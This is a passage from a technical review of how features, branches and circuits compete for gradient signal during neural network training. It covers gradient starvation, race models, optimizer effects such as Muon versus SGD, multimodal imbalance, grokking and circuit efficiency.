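| CIFAR-10, normal test images | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially altered images | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarially altered images | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Coloured digits, colour cue reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair colour of celebrities, average | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| Hair colour of celebrities, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

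The CIFAR results are indirect evidence, because nobody identified which features ordinary training had starved. The coloured digits are more informative. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A digit's colour matched its label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% in the test. Since a quarter of the labels were wrong, a network that used shape alone could score at most 75%.

When the researchers removed the shapes and left only the reversed colours, both networks scored 9.4%. The network trained with spectral decoupling had therefore still learned colour, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so shape could override them. The ordinary network had also learned shape features, but only weak ones, since it scored 23.9% with the shapes present.

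This test doesn't really confirm the derivation. At the predicted endpoint every training example has the same positive margin, so the network should match every training label, including the wrong ones. The trained network matched only 70% of them. The penalty was also turned on only at step 450, a setting the paper says was chosen using the test data.

In the celebrity test, hair colour correlated with gender, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs. The penalty used here pulled the logits towards chosen values instead of zero. The researchers chose its four hyperparameters to get the best accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO, which uses group labels, did somewhat better, at 87.8%. Overall, the tests are good evidence that holding down confidence helps weaker features, but they provide less evidence about whether it helps for the reason the theory gives.

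### Slow learning or no learning

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, point out that the 2020 theory never explicitly shows gradients diminishing during training. The objection is fair, because the definition compares the endpoints of training runs with different feature strengths. To find those endpoints, the 2020 paper follows an equation for the errors. The equation's path can differ from that of gradient descent, but both end at the same solution.

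In the earlier model of a common and a rare feature, solved numerically with f = 0.1, the signal to the rare feature falls over time from 0.05 to about 0.000005. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measured a similar decline in real networks that learn from several kinds of data.

Some later papers use "gradient starvation" for something weaker. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) approximates the loss near a minimum by a quadratic bowl that is steep in directions related to syntax and shallow in those related to meaning. The steep directions dominate the gradient, so the network learns meaning more slowly. But in a quadratic bowl, under gradient descent with very small steps, progress along one of these directions has no effect on progress along another. The shallow directions would be just as slow if the steep ones didn't exist. (With larger steps there is an indirect effect, because the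 steepest direction limits how large a learning rate training can tolerate.)

Squared error often behaves this way too. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) solves a simplified classifier with squared error and finds that the time needed to learn a feature is inversely proportional to its strength. If the majority classes have R times as many examples as the minority classes, the network learns the majority features √R times sooner, but it still learns the minority features eventually. Cross-entropy differs because the error on an example shrinks as its logit grows, whichever feature produced the logit. *Gradient Starvation* conjectures that this difference is why networks trained with squared error have been reported to be more robust.

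Starvation under cross-entropy may also only delay the learning of a feature. If a boundary can separate the data perfectly and there is no weight decay, the logits keep growing throughout training, though no faster than the logarithm of training time. The boundary gradually moves towards the one with the maximum margin, meaning the greatest distance from the nearest examples. If using a starved feature would widen that margin, the model should learn to use it after enough training.

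That depends on the data. In the model with a common and a rare feature, the examples closest to the boundary have only the common feature. Learning the rare one doesn't move them, so the maximum-margin solution ignores it. The rare feature's logit b keeps growing, but only about as fast as the logarithm of a. With f = 0.1, confidence in the rare feature reaches 66% after about 10⁴ units of training time. Reaching 90% requires a = 74, which would take about 10³² units.

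In the earlier table for u and v, by contrast, the examples that lacked the first feature kept the signal to v strong until v grew. Longer training therefore allows a starved feature to be learned if some examples depend on it, but otherwise hardly helps.

In the two-crescents test, using both coordinates would widen the margin in the input space, yet longer training didn't help. The paper attributes this to gradient descent maximizing the margin in the space of the hidden units, which can leave a small margin in the input space. With weight decay, training converges, and any starvation at that point is permanent.

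Some explanations of the preference for simple features don't involve competition. Şirin and colleagues summarize a proof by Shah and colleagues that the gradient for a feature with a simple decision boundary is consistently larger. Such a feature relates to the label in the same way on every example, so the examples' contributions to the gradient add up, while those for a complex feature partly cancel. This advantage exists before the network has learned anything. They also cite a finding by Chiang and colleagues that optimizers that don't use gradients tend to find simple solutions too. In one example, the simple solution occupied a million times more of the space of possible weights than the complex one. A network's reliance on a shortcut is therefore only weak evidence of starvation by itself.

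The features in these models are mostly linear directions. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) lists later theory on harder cases, including parity, where the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even.

### The race between pathways

In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) solve a model in which parts of the network compete, rather than features of the data.

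Their gated deep linear network has units that only add up weighted inputs, plus gates that switch units or connections on and off for each example. Unlike the gating in ReLUs, these gates are all fixed in advance, as if they were part of the dataset. With suitable gates, the network can solve problems that no linear network can. On the exclusive-or problem, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on, a gated network with four pathways, one for each example, closely reproduced the learning curve of a ReLU network trained from small initial weights.

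Under squared error, each pathway from input to output has its own error term. This term is the correlation between target and input on the examples for which the pathway is open, minus what all the pathways to that output already contribute on those examples. The update to a weight sums these terms over every pathway through it, each multiplied by the other weights along that pathway. Each pathway therefore learns only from the examples that open it, and from a residual error that it shares with competing pathways.

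If the relevant correlations all share the same singular directions and the initial weights line up with them, each weight matrix reduces to one number per direction, and each direction evolves independently.

Saxe and colleagues apply this to a routing task. A network has M banks of input neurons and M banks of output neurons, and each example switches on one of each, which makes M² possible tasks. All tasks pass through the same hidden weights. Let g be the strength of the input weights (the output weights have the same strength) and h that of the hidden weights. For a target of size 1 and inputs of unit size, the residual is r = 1 − g²h, and

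rate of g = (1/M) × g × h × r

rate of h = g² × r

The hidden weights grow faster because every task trains them, while only one task in M trains a given bank's input weights. The quantity M × g² − h² stays constant during training because its two terms grow at the same rate. This means h can be written in terms of g, so a single equation describes the entire run. It also means that when the weights start small, the hidden weights grow about √M times as much as the input weights.

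The same tasks have another solution, in which every combination of input and output has a dedicated pathway. This solution can also reach zero training loss, but each dedicated pathway learns from only one of the M² tasks.

We can let the two solutions compete in one network with M = 2, and therefore four tasks. The shared pathway follows the equations above with 1/M = ½. In a dedicated pathway, all three layers start at the same strength k and stay equal as they grow at the rate ¼ × k² × r. The outputs of the two pathways add up, so both growth rates depend on the same residual, r = 1 − g²h − k³.

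If every weight starts at 0.2, each pathway initially contributes 0.2³ = 0.008 of the target. By the end of training, the shared pathway contributes 0.975 and the dedicated pathway 0.025. The dedicated pathway would have reached 1 by itself, but the shared pathway removed the residual first, and without a residual neither pathway gets any gradient signal. The dedicated pathway stays in the network at about three times its initial strength because nothing in this model pushes it back down.

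Larger initial weights in the dedicated pathway can change the result. For the two pathways to end up equal, these weights have to start at about 0.37, which makes the dedicated pathway's initial contribution roughly six times that of the shared pathway.

These outcomes have the same training loss but perform differently on new tasks. Unlike dedicated pathways, a shared pathway can connect an input bank to an output bank that it was never paired with in training, as long as each was trained with some other partner. The advantage of sharing shrinks when training covers fewer pairs. In simulations with M = 10, the shared solution won reliably once training covered about 40% of the pairs. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, where they built up to 10,000 tasks by combining input transformations, such as rotations, with output transformations,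 such as permutations. These experiments still used gated linear networks with gates set by hand, so they tested the effect of realistic data more than the effect of a realistic architecture.

The result also depends on small initial weights. Networks with large initial weights learned the training tasks equally well, but formed no shared representation and failed on the untrained pairs. Their sensitivities barely changed during training, which is the regime where the starvation theorem applies. The two theories therefore describe different kinds of training, and a real network may not fit either one closely.

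### Frequencies inside one neuron

Competition can also occur within a single neuron. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a prime p. In a network with p = 23 and 512 hidden neurons, each neuron's random initial weights contained a mixture of cosine waves at all 11 possible frequencies. After training, the neuron's input weights followed a single cosine wave across the 23 possible numbers, and its output weights followed a wave of the same frequency.

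For each frequency in a neuron, let A be the size of the wave in the input weights, B its size in the output weights and D the mismatch between their phases. The phases match (D = 0) when the output phase is twice the input phase. While the weights are still small,

rate of A ≈ 2p × A × B × cos D

rate of B ≈ p × A² × cos D

rate of D ≈ −p × (4B − A²/B) × sin D

Waves grow faster when they are larger or better matched. As they grow, their mismatch usually shrinks, which speeds up their growth further. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism, in which the initial weights set each frequency's starting size and mismatch. They prove that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate with high probability.

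A small initial lead is enough for one frequency to pull far ahead of another. Suppose two frequencies both have perfectly matched phases and A = √2 × B, a ratio that the equations preserve. Each B then grows at a rate of 2p × B². If the two values of B start at 0.020 and 0.016, the leader is 25% larger. By the time it has grown tenfold to 0.20, the other has reached only 0.057, so the leader is 3.5 times as large.

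These equations contain no residual error, and no frequency appears in another's equation. Early in training the network gives almost equal probability to every answer, so the error signals are nearly constant, and each frequency grows as it would if the others were absent. The losing frequencies fall behind because they grow more slowly, not because the leader reduces their gradient, and the leader is already far ahead when the errors start to shrink. When He and colleagues trained on only part of the data, weight decay later removed most of what remained of the losing frequencies, during the delayed generalization known as grokking.

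The proofs assume small initial weights, neurons that square their input, and training on every possible sum. Squaring makes the mathematics tractable but often makes training unstable, because a few neurons outgrow the rest. With ReLUs, a neuron that starts with a single frequency mostly keeps it, though it also picks up small amounts of that frequency's multiples.

When p is prime, the task does not favor any frequency over another for a given neuron. Neurons trained with the same loss function and data learned different frequencies because their random initial weights differed, and together the 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

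## Experiments on which features and branches get the signal

The solvable models imply that if one part of a network learns little because another part has already removed the error, holding the second part fixed should let the first learn more. Two groups tested this in 2026, one by measuring gradients and the other by measuring how close a component came to its target.

### Holding one branch still

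Li and Su (2026), in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, studied models that diagnose cancer from microscope slides. A slide is too large to process at once, so the models cut it into patches and combine the results. Some of the evidence is in the tissue's composition (the proportion of each kind of patch), and some is in how the patches are arranged. Li and Su's model has a branch for each. The composition branch sorts patches into 32 types and ignores their positions, while the graph branch links each patch to its eight nearest neighbours.

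The two branches' outputs add up to the logit, as u and v did earlier, so the remaining error limits the graph branch's gradient. That gradient's length can't exceed the root-mean-square error times the root-mean-square sensitivity of the branch's output to its weights.

When both branches trained together, the graph branch's gradient faded and accuracy levelled off. In a staged run, Li and Su trained the composition branch alone for 10 passes through the data, froze it, and then trained the graph branch for 30 passes. This time the graph branch's gradient rebounded.

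Besides freezing the composition branch, Li and Su added a loss term in the second stage that penalizes the graph branch if shuffling the patches' positions barely changes its internal representation. Without this term, the gradient faded again even with the composition branch frozen. The term sends its own gradient into the graph branch however small the prediction error is, so some of the rebound may come from that gradient.

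The final scores (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) point the same way:

| Training | Prostate cancer grading | Breast cancer subtype |
|---|---|---|
| Composition branch only | 0.903 | 0.949 |
| Graph branch only | 0.922 | 0.961 |
| Both together | 0.930 | 0.977 |
| Both together, different learning rates | 0.935 | 0.979 |
| Staged, no shuffling term | 0.915 | 0.976 |
| Staged, with shuffling term | 0.943 | 0.984 |

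Staging without the extra term did slightly worse than ordinary joint training. This is not very surprising, because freezing the composition branch stops it from removing more error but doesn't restore the error it has already removed.

One artificial task in the paper uses bags of 50 handwritten digits, and the label depends only on whether five particular digits lie close together. Joint training scored 0.684 and staged training 0.987. Composition does not predict the label in this task, so no useful feature was taking the signal. Li and Su suggest that the composition branch was fitting noise in the training examples.

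Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) report a cleaner test in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger model. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, plus a bias, a list of numbers that is the same for every activation. If the activations have a large mean, either the bias or the features can reproduce it.

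The test used synthetic activations whose mean was 20 times as large as their spread. In normal training, the features captured the mean within about 100,000 steps, while the bias had reached only 87% of it after a million. With all the features frozen, the bias reached 99% in about 120,000 steps. The features had been removing the residual error that the bias learns from, much as the shared pathway in the race model removed the error that the dedicated pathway learns from.

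Competition doesn't explain why the features captured the mean before the bias did. A feature's weights multiply the input, so their gradient grows with the size of the mean, but the bias's gradient does not. Simon and colleagues confirmed this by varying the mean from 10 to 200 while keeping its ratio to the spread fixed. Even with an optimizer that moves every parameter by the same amount at each step, the features captured the mean within a few thousand steps, while after a million steps the bias had reached about 60% of a mean of 10 and had barely moved towards a mean of 200.

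The slow bias also affects other parts of the autoencoder. A feature that never activates, called a dead feature, gets no gradient, and a large mean can hold a feature's input below zero on every example. Only a change in the bias can revive such a feature. With the bias frozen, these features stayed dead for the whole run. Setting the bias to a typical activation before training cut the share of features that start out dead from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures.

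The freezing comparison used only synthetic data. In autoencoders trained on three real models, the bias had captured less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 steps. This result fits the same account, but the difference in gradient size alone might explain it.

### Networks with several kinds of input

Networks that combine inputs such as images and sound often have separate branches. Each kind of input, or modality, has its own encoder, and all the encoders train on one loss. *MILES* (2025) notes that the combined network often does no better than the best single-input network. It cites a 2022 study by Huang and colleagues, who concluded that the inputs compete during joint training and that the network learns only a few of them well. *SiMO* (2026) credits that study with the term "modality competition".

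In *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022), Wu and colleagues proposed tracking the imbalance during training with "conditional learning speed", the logarithm of the ratio between the learning speeds of two sets of weights. They used it as a proxy for how much the network relies on one input given the other, and designed a training algorithm to keep the learning speeds for the two inputs closer together.

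Later papers mostly attribute the imbalance to a shared residual error. *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement* (2025) describes two phases. Early in training, the input that correlates better with the label gets larger gradients, and the final classifier's weights on it grow, which increases its gradients further. Late in training, the error is close to zero, so the weaker input gets almost no signal. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* derives the late phase for a linear classifier on text and images. In that setup, the text has less noise and removes the error first.

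*SiMO* applies the idea to self-driving cars. A laser scanner measures three-dimensional shape directly, while the camera branch has to infer it from a flat image. *SiMO* hypothesizes that the scanner branch therefore learns faster and suppresses the camera branch, and argues that ordinary joint training makes this largely inevitable.

Many remedies adjust the gradients or the loss. *MILES* lists methods that stop training each input once it has converged, give each input its own loss, or rescale the gradients during training. But *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites a theoretical result that joint training can pass through a phase in which the network uses only one input, leaving a lasting bias that rescaling can't fully correct.

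The problem also comes up when all the inputs share one encoder. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) sums the gradients from images, video, audio and audio-visual pairs before each update, so that no single kind of data determines the encoder's updates for a while. The largest gradient still has the most influence on the sum.

Evidence from how a trained model uses its inputs is harder to interpret. *The More, the Merrier* (2025) compared the samples an audio-visual model got right with those answered correctly from audio or vision alone. The combined model and vision alone were both right on 39% of the samples, while audio alone accounted for only about 2%. The paper describes this as visual dominance, but the audio may have carried less information about the answer.

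Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Whence the Voice?*, found a larger imbalance, between two sources of sound rather than between sound and vision. They trained a network to match a mixed soundtrack to the parts of a picture that produce the sound. Each test picture was two video frames side by side, with their soundtracks added together, and the network marked the source of the sound on a heatmap. For each picture, they labelled the source that overlapped more with the heatmap as dominant. The heatmap located the dominant source in 61.70% of cases and the other in 3.62%.

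Choosing the winner afterwards guarantees some gap, but not one this large. The overlap score is the area the heatmap and the source share, divided by the total area they cover. A score of 0.3 counted as a success. A heatmap that exactly covered two sources of equal size would score 0.5 on both.

It is less clear that the second source received too little gradient. The loss rewards regions that already match the sound well and penalizes those that match it poorly, and according to the paper's analysis, this leads to one source dominating after any initial imbalance. The network may still have learned something, since a kind of sound that loses in one picture may win in others.

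### When more data changes the preferred feature

Features also compete when they arrive through the same input. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* cites a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues as showing that an easily learned predictor can dominate more reliable features.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, worked out when more data should reverse this preference. They treat learning as a compression problem. To send someone the labels of N examples, one can first describe a predictor and then send whatever extra information the predictor leaves out. The total cost in bits is

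cost of describing the predictor + N × average cost per label

A shortcut takes fewer bits to describe but more bits to encode each label. Suppose a predictor based on a digit's shape takes 2,000 more bits to describe than one based on its colour, but saves 0.2 bits per label. The colour predictor then uses fewer bits in total when there are fewer than 10,000 examples, and the shape predictor does when there are more.

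To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones. Each image also had a colour that tended to match the label and a watermark that revealed which of several sources the image came from. In one set of runs, more data made the networks more robust by shifting their reliance from colour to shape. In the other, where the watermarks were informative but there were many patterns to memorize, more data shifted their reliance from shape to watermarks. This made the networks less robust, because watermarks don't help on images from a new source.

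The theory also correctly predicted that the switch would come earlier when colour was less reliable and later when there were more watermark patterns. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

The theory fits the results impressively, but it depends on the networks more than it appears to. Marty and colleagues estimated a predictor's description length by training networks on one feature with the others scrambled, then adding up the extra loss before the networks had learned it. "Simple" therefore means "learnable from few examples". The learning curves for separate features were enough to predict which one would dominate, but the theory assumes that one has to. It doesn't explain why a network with room for both would make little use of one, which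 gradient starvation could partly explain.

### What the optimizer changes

Changing the optimizer can change which features a network learns to rely on, even when the training data stay the same. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model, works on a whole weight matrix at once. It uses the singular value decomposition to split the update into perpendicular patterns, then gives every pattern the same size.

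Suppose the gradient of a 2 × 2 weight matrix has 5.05 in both diagonal positions and 4.95 in the other two. This is the sum of a strong pattern of size 10, in which all four weights move together, and a weak pattern of size 0.1, in which the diagonal weights move one way and the other two move the opposite way. If the gradient stays the same for a while, the three optimizers take these steps (up to the learning rate):

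| Optimizer | Diagonal weights | Other two weights | Strong pattern : weak pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5.05 | 4.95 | 100 : 1 |
| Adam | 1 | 1 | Weak pattern missing |
| Muon | 1 | 0 | 1 : 1 |

Adam loses the weak pattern here because both patterns use the same weights. If one weight had a gradient of 10 and another 0.1, Adam would take equal steps on both. Adam can therefore boost a weak feature that has its own weights, but it may do nothing for one that shares its weights with a strong feature. Muon boosts the weak feature in both cases.

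*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares how gradient descent and an idealized version of Muon train a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights. Gradient descent learns a component of strength s in time proportional to 1/s, so the strongest component is learned first. Under idealized Muon, all components grow at the same speed and each takes time proportional to √s, so the weakest finishes first. A component four times as strong as another therefore takes a quarter as long to learn under gradient descent, but twice as long under idealized Muon.

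They then trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position indicated the correct digit. To see which cue a network relied on, they tested it on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. The network relied mainly on the digit's shape when trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but ended up relying more on the pixel when trained with Muon.

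When the pixel was faint, shape was the stronger cue, so SGD learned shape first and reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without a pixel. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better. Equalizing the signal therefore helps when the weaker feature is the one we want the model to learn.

An optimizer that makes everything grow at the same speed can also remove a useful advantage, the head start that the shared pathway has in the race model. Dragutinović and colleagues repeated the routing task of Saxe and colleagues with seven input and seven output domains, training on only 14 of the 49 possible pairs. SGD found a shared solution that also worked on the other 35. Idealized Muon fitted the training pairs just as well but failed on the rest.

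A small transformer behaved similarly. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but after training with Muon, it did poorly on −2. The SGD network relied more on one attention head, while the Muon network used its heads more equally.

*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* shows that an optimizer's advantage can depend on what else the network is free to learn. In one task, the label depended on one of three pairs of signals, and the rarest pair mattered in only 10% of the examples. The network also received a large number of inputs that were pure noise. In a second version, the researchers froze the first-layer weights attached to those background inputs:

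| Optimizer | Accuracy on rarest pair, all weights trained | Accuracy on rarest pair, background weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 55.6% | 84.9% |
| Adam | 56.0% | 88.6% |
| Muon | 67.6% | 84.4% |

Muon's 12-point lead over SGD disappeared, although the rare pair was still equally rare. Learning from noise had apparently held back all three optimizers, and Muon the least. The network may have used the noise to memorize individual training examples, which removed the error from which it would have learned the rare pair. The paper does not establish the mechanism, and freezing also greatly reduces the number of trainable weights.

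In another noisy task from the same paper, all three optimizers scored about 50%, which is chance, on the hardest half of the examples. Freezing the weights from the irrelevant inputs raised the scores to between 68% and 71%. Hiding those inputs only after training left the scores at about 50%, so the noise interfered with learning the rule, not just with applying it after training.

Muon did worst in a third task. The label was the majority vote of 17 weak signals, and one stronger cue agreed with the label about 90% of the time in training. On test examples where the cue was wrong, the network trained with Muon was right 24.7% of the time, compared with 35.7% for SGD and 38.3% for Adam. When the cue was removed from training, all three optimizers reached about 80% accuracy overall.

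This result is the opposite of what one might expect if Muon simply boosted weak features. A likely explanation is that the cue and the votes all correlate with the same label, so early in training they may form a single pattern in the gradient, which Muon can't separate. These comparisons used three random seeds and a small range of learning rates, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

### Planted features and natural circuits

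The freezing tests work because the competitors (the composition branch, the autoencoder's bias and the connections from noise inputs) each have separate weights by design. Circuits in a language model usually overlap. Li and Subramani found many of the same components in the circuits for unrelated tasks, so freezing one circuit would also stop parts of others from learning.

A planted feature is also a property of the input, while a circuit is a computation inside the network. Planting a bright pixel can show which cue a network relies on, but not which weights received the gradient or whether the network used separate weights for the pixel and the digit's shape. Two circuits could compete while using the same feature, as two methods of adding the same numbers would. Because the experimenters chose how strong and how common each cue was, their results also don't show how often cues compete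 this way in ordinary training data.

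## Experiments on competing circuits in small transformers

When a network learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, it can fit the training examples by storing an answer for each pair of numbers or by using a general method that also works on pairs it has not seen. Both approaches use the same inputs, so any competition is between computations, not features. Researchers know that the general method represents each number as an angle and adds the angles, using cosine waves like those that He and colleagues found in the neurons they studied. There are only 12,769 pairs, so researchers can check every one.

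### Grokking and circuit efficiency

Small networks trained on some of these pairs often show grokking. They soon reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs, while accuracy on the held-out pairs stays near chance. Thousands of steps later, accuracy on the held-out pairs climbs steeply, often to 100%. The training loss was already close to zero before the climb, so the cause of the climb is not obvious.

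Varma and colleagues explain the delay in generalization with two families of circuits, one memorizing and one generalizing. They define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). After the network has fitted the data, larger logits still reduce the cross-entropy loss, but weight decay penalizes the norm needed to produce them. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the memorizing circuit dominates first, and training then weakens it while strengthening the generalizing one.

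To check that these ingredients are enough, they simulated two circuits as fixed lookup tables with adjustable strengths, g for the generalizing circuit and m for the memorizing one. Both tables give the right answer on every training example, so the correct logit is g + m, and the slope of the cross-entropy is the same for g as for m. Only weight decay tells them apart. A circuit of strength s has a norm of P × s^(1/κ), where P is its norm at strength 1 and κ plays the role of the number of layers. At the minimum, weight decay has to balance the same push on both strengths, so

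P_g² × g^(2/κ − 1) = P_m² × m^(2/κ − 1)

With the values in the simulation (P_g = 1, P_m = 2 and κ = 1.2), g ends up eight times as large as m. The weight decay strength α cancels out. If κ is 2 or more, the minimum uses only the more efficient circuit.

The difference in speed comes from the starting weights. Each circuit's strength is the product of two weights, one of which starts at zero. The other starts at 1 in the memorizing circuit but at 0.005 in the generalizing circuit, which makes the first signal to the generalizing circuit 200 times weaker. The memorizing circuit therefore grows first and removes most of the error, but weight decay stops it from removing all of it. The remaining error slowly strengthens the generalizing circuit. As that circuit grows, the error shrinks further, until weight decay outweighs the push on m and the memorizing circuit fades. The race model of Saxe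 and colleagues had no such force pushing the losing pathway back down.

Varma and colleagues found that both ingredients mattered. When they made the generalizing circuit less efficient than the other, it never grew. The test loss fell at the same time as the training loss when they gave the two circuits the same starting weights.

### The critical dataset size and two reversals

Memorizing more examples takes more weight norm, but a general method needs the same amount however many examples there are. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size, and generalizing more efficient above it. The argument resembles the one Marty and colleagues made about colour and shape, with weight norm in place of description length.

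Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers. They trained on random labels to get networks that only memorize. To get networks that only generalize, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks whose logits came almost entirely from the angle method. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger parameter norm to produce a given logit, while the generalizing networks did not. But efficiency varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

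The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed, which is called "ungrokking". To test this, the researchers took networks that had learned from all the pairs and trained them further on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from 100% to near zero. Networks often forget old material when they train on new examples, but here the researchers only removed examples. The threshold was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as it should be if α cancels out. Many other arithmetic and permutation tasks gave similar results.

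Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and the network may settle on a mixture. Varma and colleagues call the result "semi-grokking", a late rise to middling test accuracy. They trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six showed semi-grokking, including one that ended with 83% test accuracy. Another network stayed at about 55% for ten million passes through the data before it reached 100%. The theory permitted semi-grokking but did not require it, so this result supports the theory less strongly than the sharp threshold in ungrokking does.

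The critical size is also less well defined than the theory suggests. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with 2,000 pairs, whereas networks that started from the generalizing solution kept 70% with only 800 to 1,000. The final mixture therefore depends on the path training takes, not only on which circuit is more efficient.

### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay, though more slowly and less reliably. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, but argue that it makes the explanation incomplete rather than wrong. Gradient descent may itself favor efficient circuits. If this effect adds to that of weight decay, weakening weight decay should slow grokking but not stop it, which matches what researchers have observed.

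Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that once their networks had fitted the training data, the updates soon pointed largely towards scaling up all the logits, which changes none of the answers. In the output layers, the updates' cosine similarity with this direction reached 0.9. The logits then grew until rounding errors set in. Adding less than about one part in eight million to a 32-bit number leaves it unchanged, so when the correct logit leads the others by about 16, the computed loss is exactly zero. The error signal for the correct answer disappears, and learning stalls.

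Replacing softmax with a function that grows linearly instead of exponentially let networks grok without weight decay, even as their weight norm rose. Another experiment removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, since that part mostly scales the logits. A transformer trained this way on subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no long delay.

A falling weight norm is therefore not necessary for grokking, which counts against any account in which the fall itself causes grokking. The reply from Varma and colleagues is more consistent with this result. They suggest, as one possibility, that the missing effect may be gradient descent's tendency to increase the margin relative to the weight norm, and Prieto and colleagues argue that rounding errors cut this process short.

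### A few neurons grow and the rest shrink

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for the two circuits among individual neurons. Their main network had a single hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs and was not a transformer. Its input was a string of 40 bits, and the correct answer depended on the parity of three of them. The network had to learn which three from 1,000 examples.

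To find which neurons the predictions depended on, the researchers removed those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. During memorization, the network needed a large share of the layer's neurons. The number needed dropped sharply at the time of grokking, and in five runs the final subnetwork had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Eight neurons are enough to give each combination of the three bits its own neuron, and the paper also constructs a solution with six.

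Until shortly before the transition, these few neurons had about the same average norm as the rest. Their norm then grew rapidly while that of the other neurons decayed, and soon they alone could reproduce the whole network's predictions. Part of this result is guaranteed because the method picks the neurons that end up with the largest weights, but the method doesn't guarantee that the growth is so sudden or that it coincides with the rise in test accuracy.

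Merrill and colleagues describe grokking as competition between a sparse and a dense subnetwork. Even the dense subnetwork does more than memorize. Before it grokked, a two-layer transformer trained on modular addition scored above chance, about as well as expected if it had stored the training pairs and learned that a + b equals b + a.

Weight norms alone don't show whether the neurons that won the competition reduced the gradient to the others. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno et al., 2026) reports direct measurements of the gradient at each neuron. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs and were trained with Adam on addition modulo 31. Some neurons in the first layer consistently received smaller gradients than others, and those neurons ended up with small outgoing weights.

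The researchers measured how evenly the outgoing weights were spread across neurons using an effective number of neurons, which is 256 if all outgoing weights are equally large and 1 if only one neuron has any. This number was close to 256 when the network first fitted the training data and had dropped to about 154 by the time it generalized. The researchers then rescaled every neuron's gradient to the same length without changing its direction. The network trained this way used the same angle method but spread it over almost the whole layer. Its test accuracy was slightly lower, at 97.6% instead of 99.8%.

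Three variants show which quantity matters:

| Change to each neuron's update | Effective neurons |
|---|---|
| None | 155 |
| Gradients made equal in length | 254 |
| Only weight decay rescaled, neuron by neuron | 254 |
| Gradients made equal, ratio of gradient to weight decay kept as before | 147 |

The number of neurons in use therefore depends on how large each neuron's gradient is relative to its weight decay. The gradient's absolute size matters little, because in this set-up Adam rescales the sum of the gradient and the weight decay. Weak gradients remove a neuron from the circuit only when combined with weight decay's steady pull towards zero.

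The result also shows that a network can generalize without being sparse. A small set of neurons took over when Merrill and colleagues' networks grokked, but the network with 254 effective neurons grokked too. Sparsity can still affect later learning. The concentrated network learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data, while the spread-out one took 1,540, largely because the concentrated network had spare neurons to use.

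### The explaining-away lemma

The circuits in these accounts operate in parallel and add to the same logits. In *Grokking as Structural Inference*, Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) consider two parts in sequence, where the attention layer determines what the feed-forward layer receives. They argue that the feed-forward layer can memorize the training data before the attention layer has learned which positions to attend to, and that this cuts off the signal the attention layer needs to learn them. They call this "explaining away", a term from statistics for cases where one cause accounts for the evidence and leaves less support for another.

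The transformer has one layer and one attention head. The input has five tokens: a start marker, the first number, a plus sign, the second number and an equals sign. At the equals sign, the head gives each position j a score ℓⱼ, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights αⱼ that sum to one. A value matrix computes a vector vⱼ from the token at each position. The head outputs h, the average of these vectors weighted by αⱼ, and the feed-forward part turns h into logits.

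The lemma limits the gradient at each attention score:

size of the slope of the loss in ℓⱼ ≤ 2 × K × V × √(2 × loss)

Here K is the maximum rate at which the logits can change with h, and V is the largest factor by which the value matrix can stretch a vector. The lemma assumes that the token codes have length at most 1. It implies that if K and V stay bounded while the loss on an example goes to zero, the gradient at the attention scores goes to zero at least as fast as the square root of the loss.

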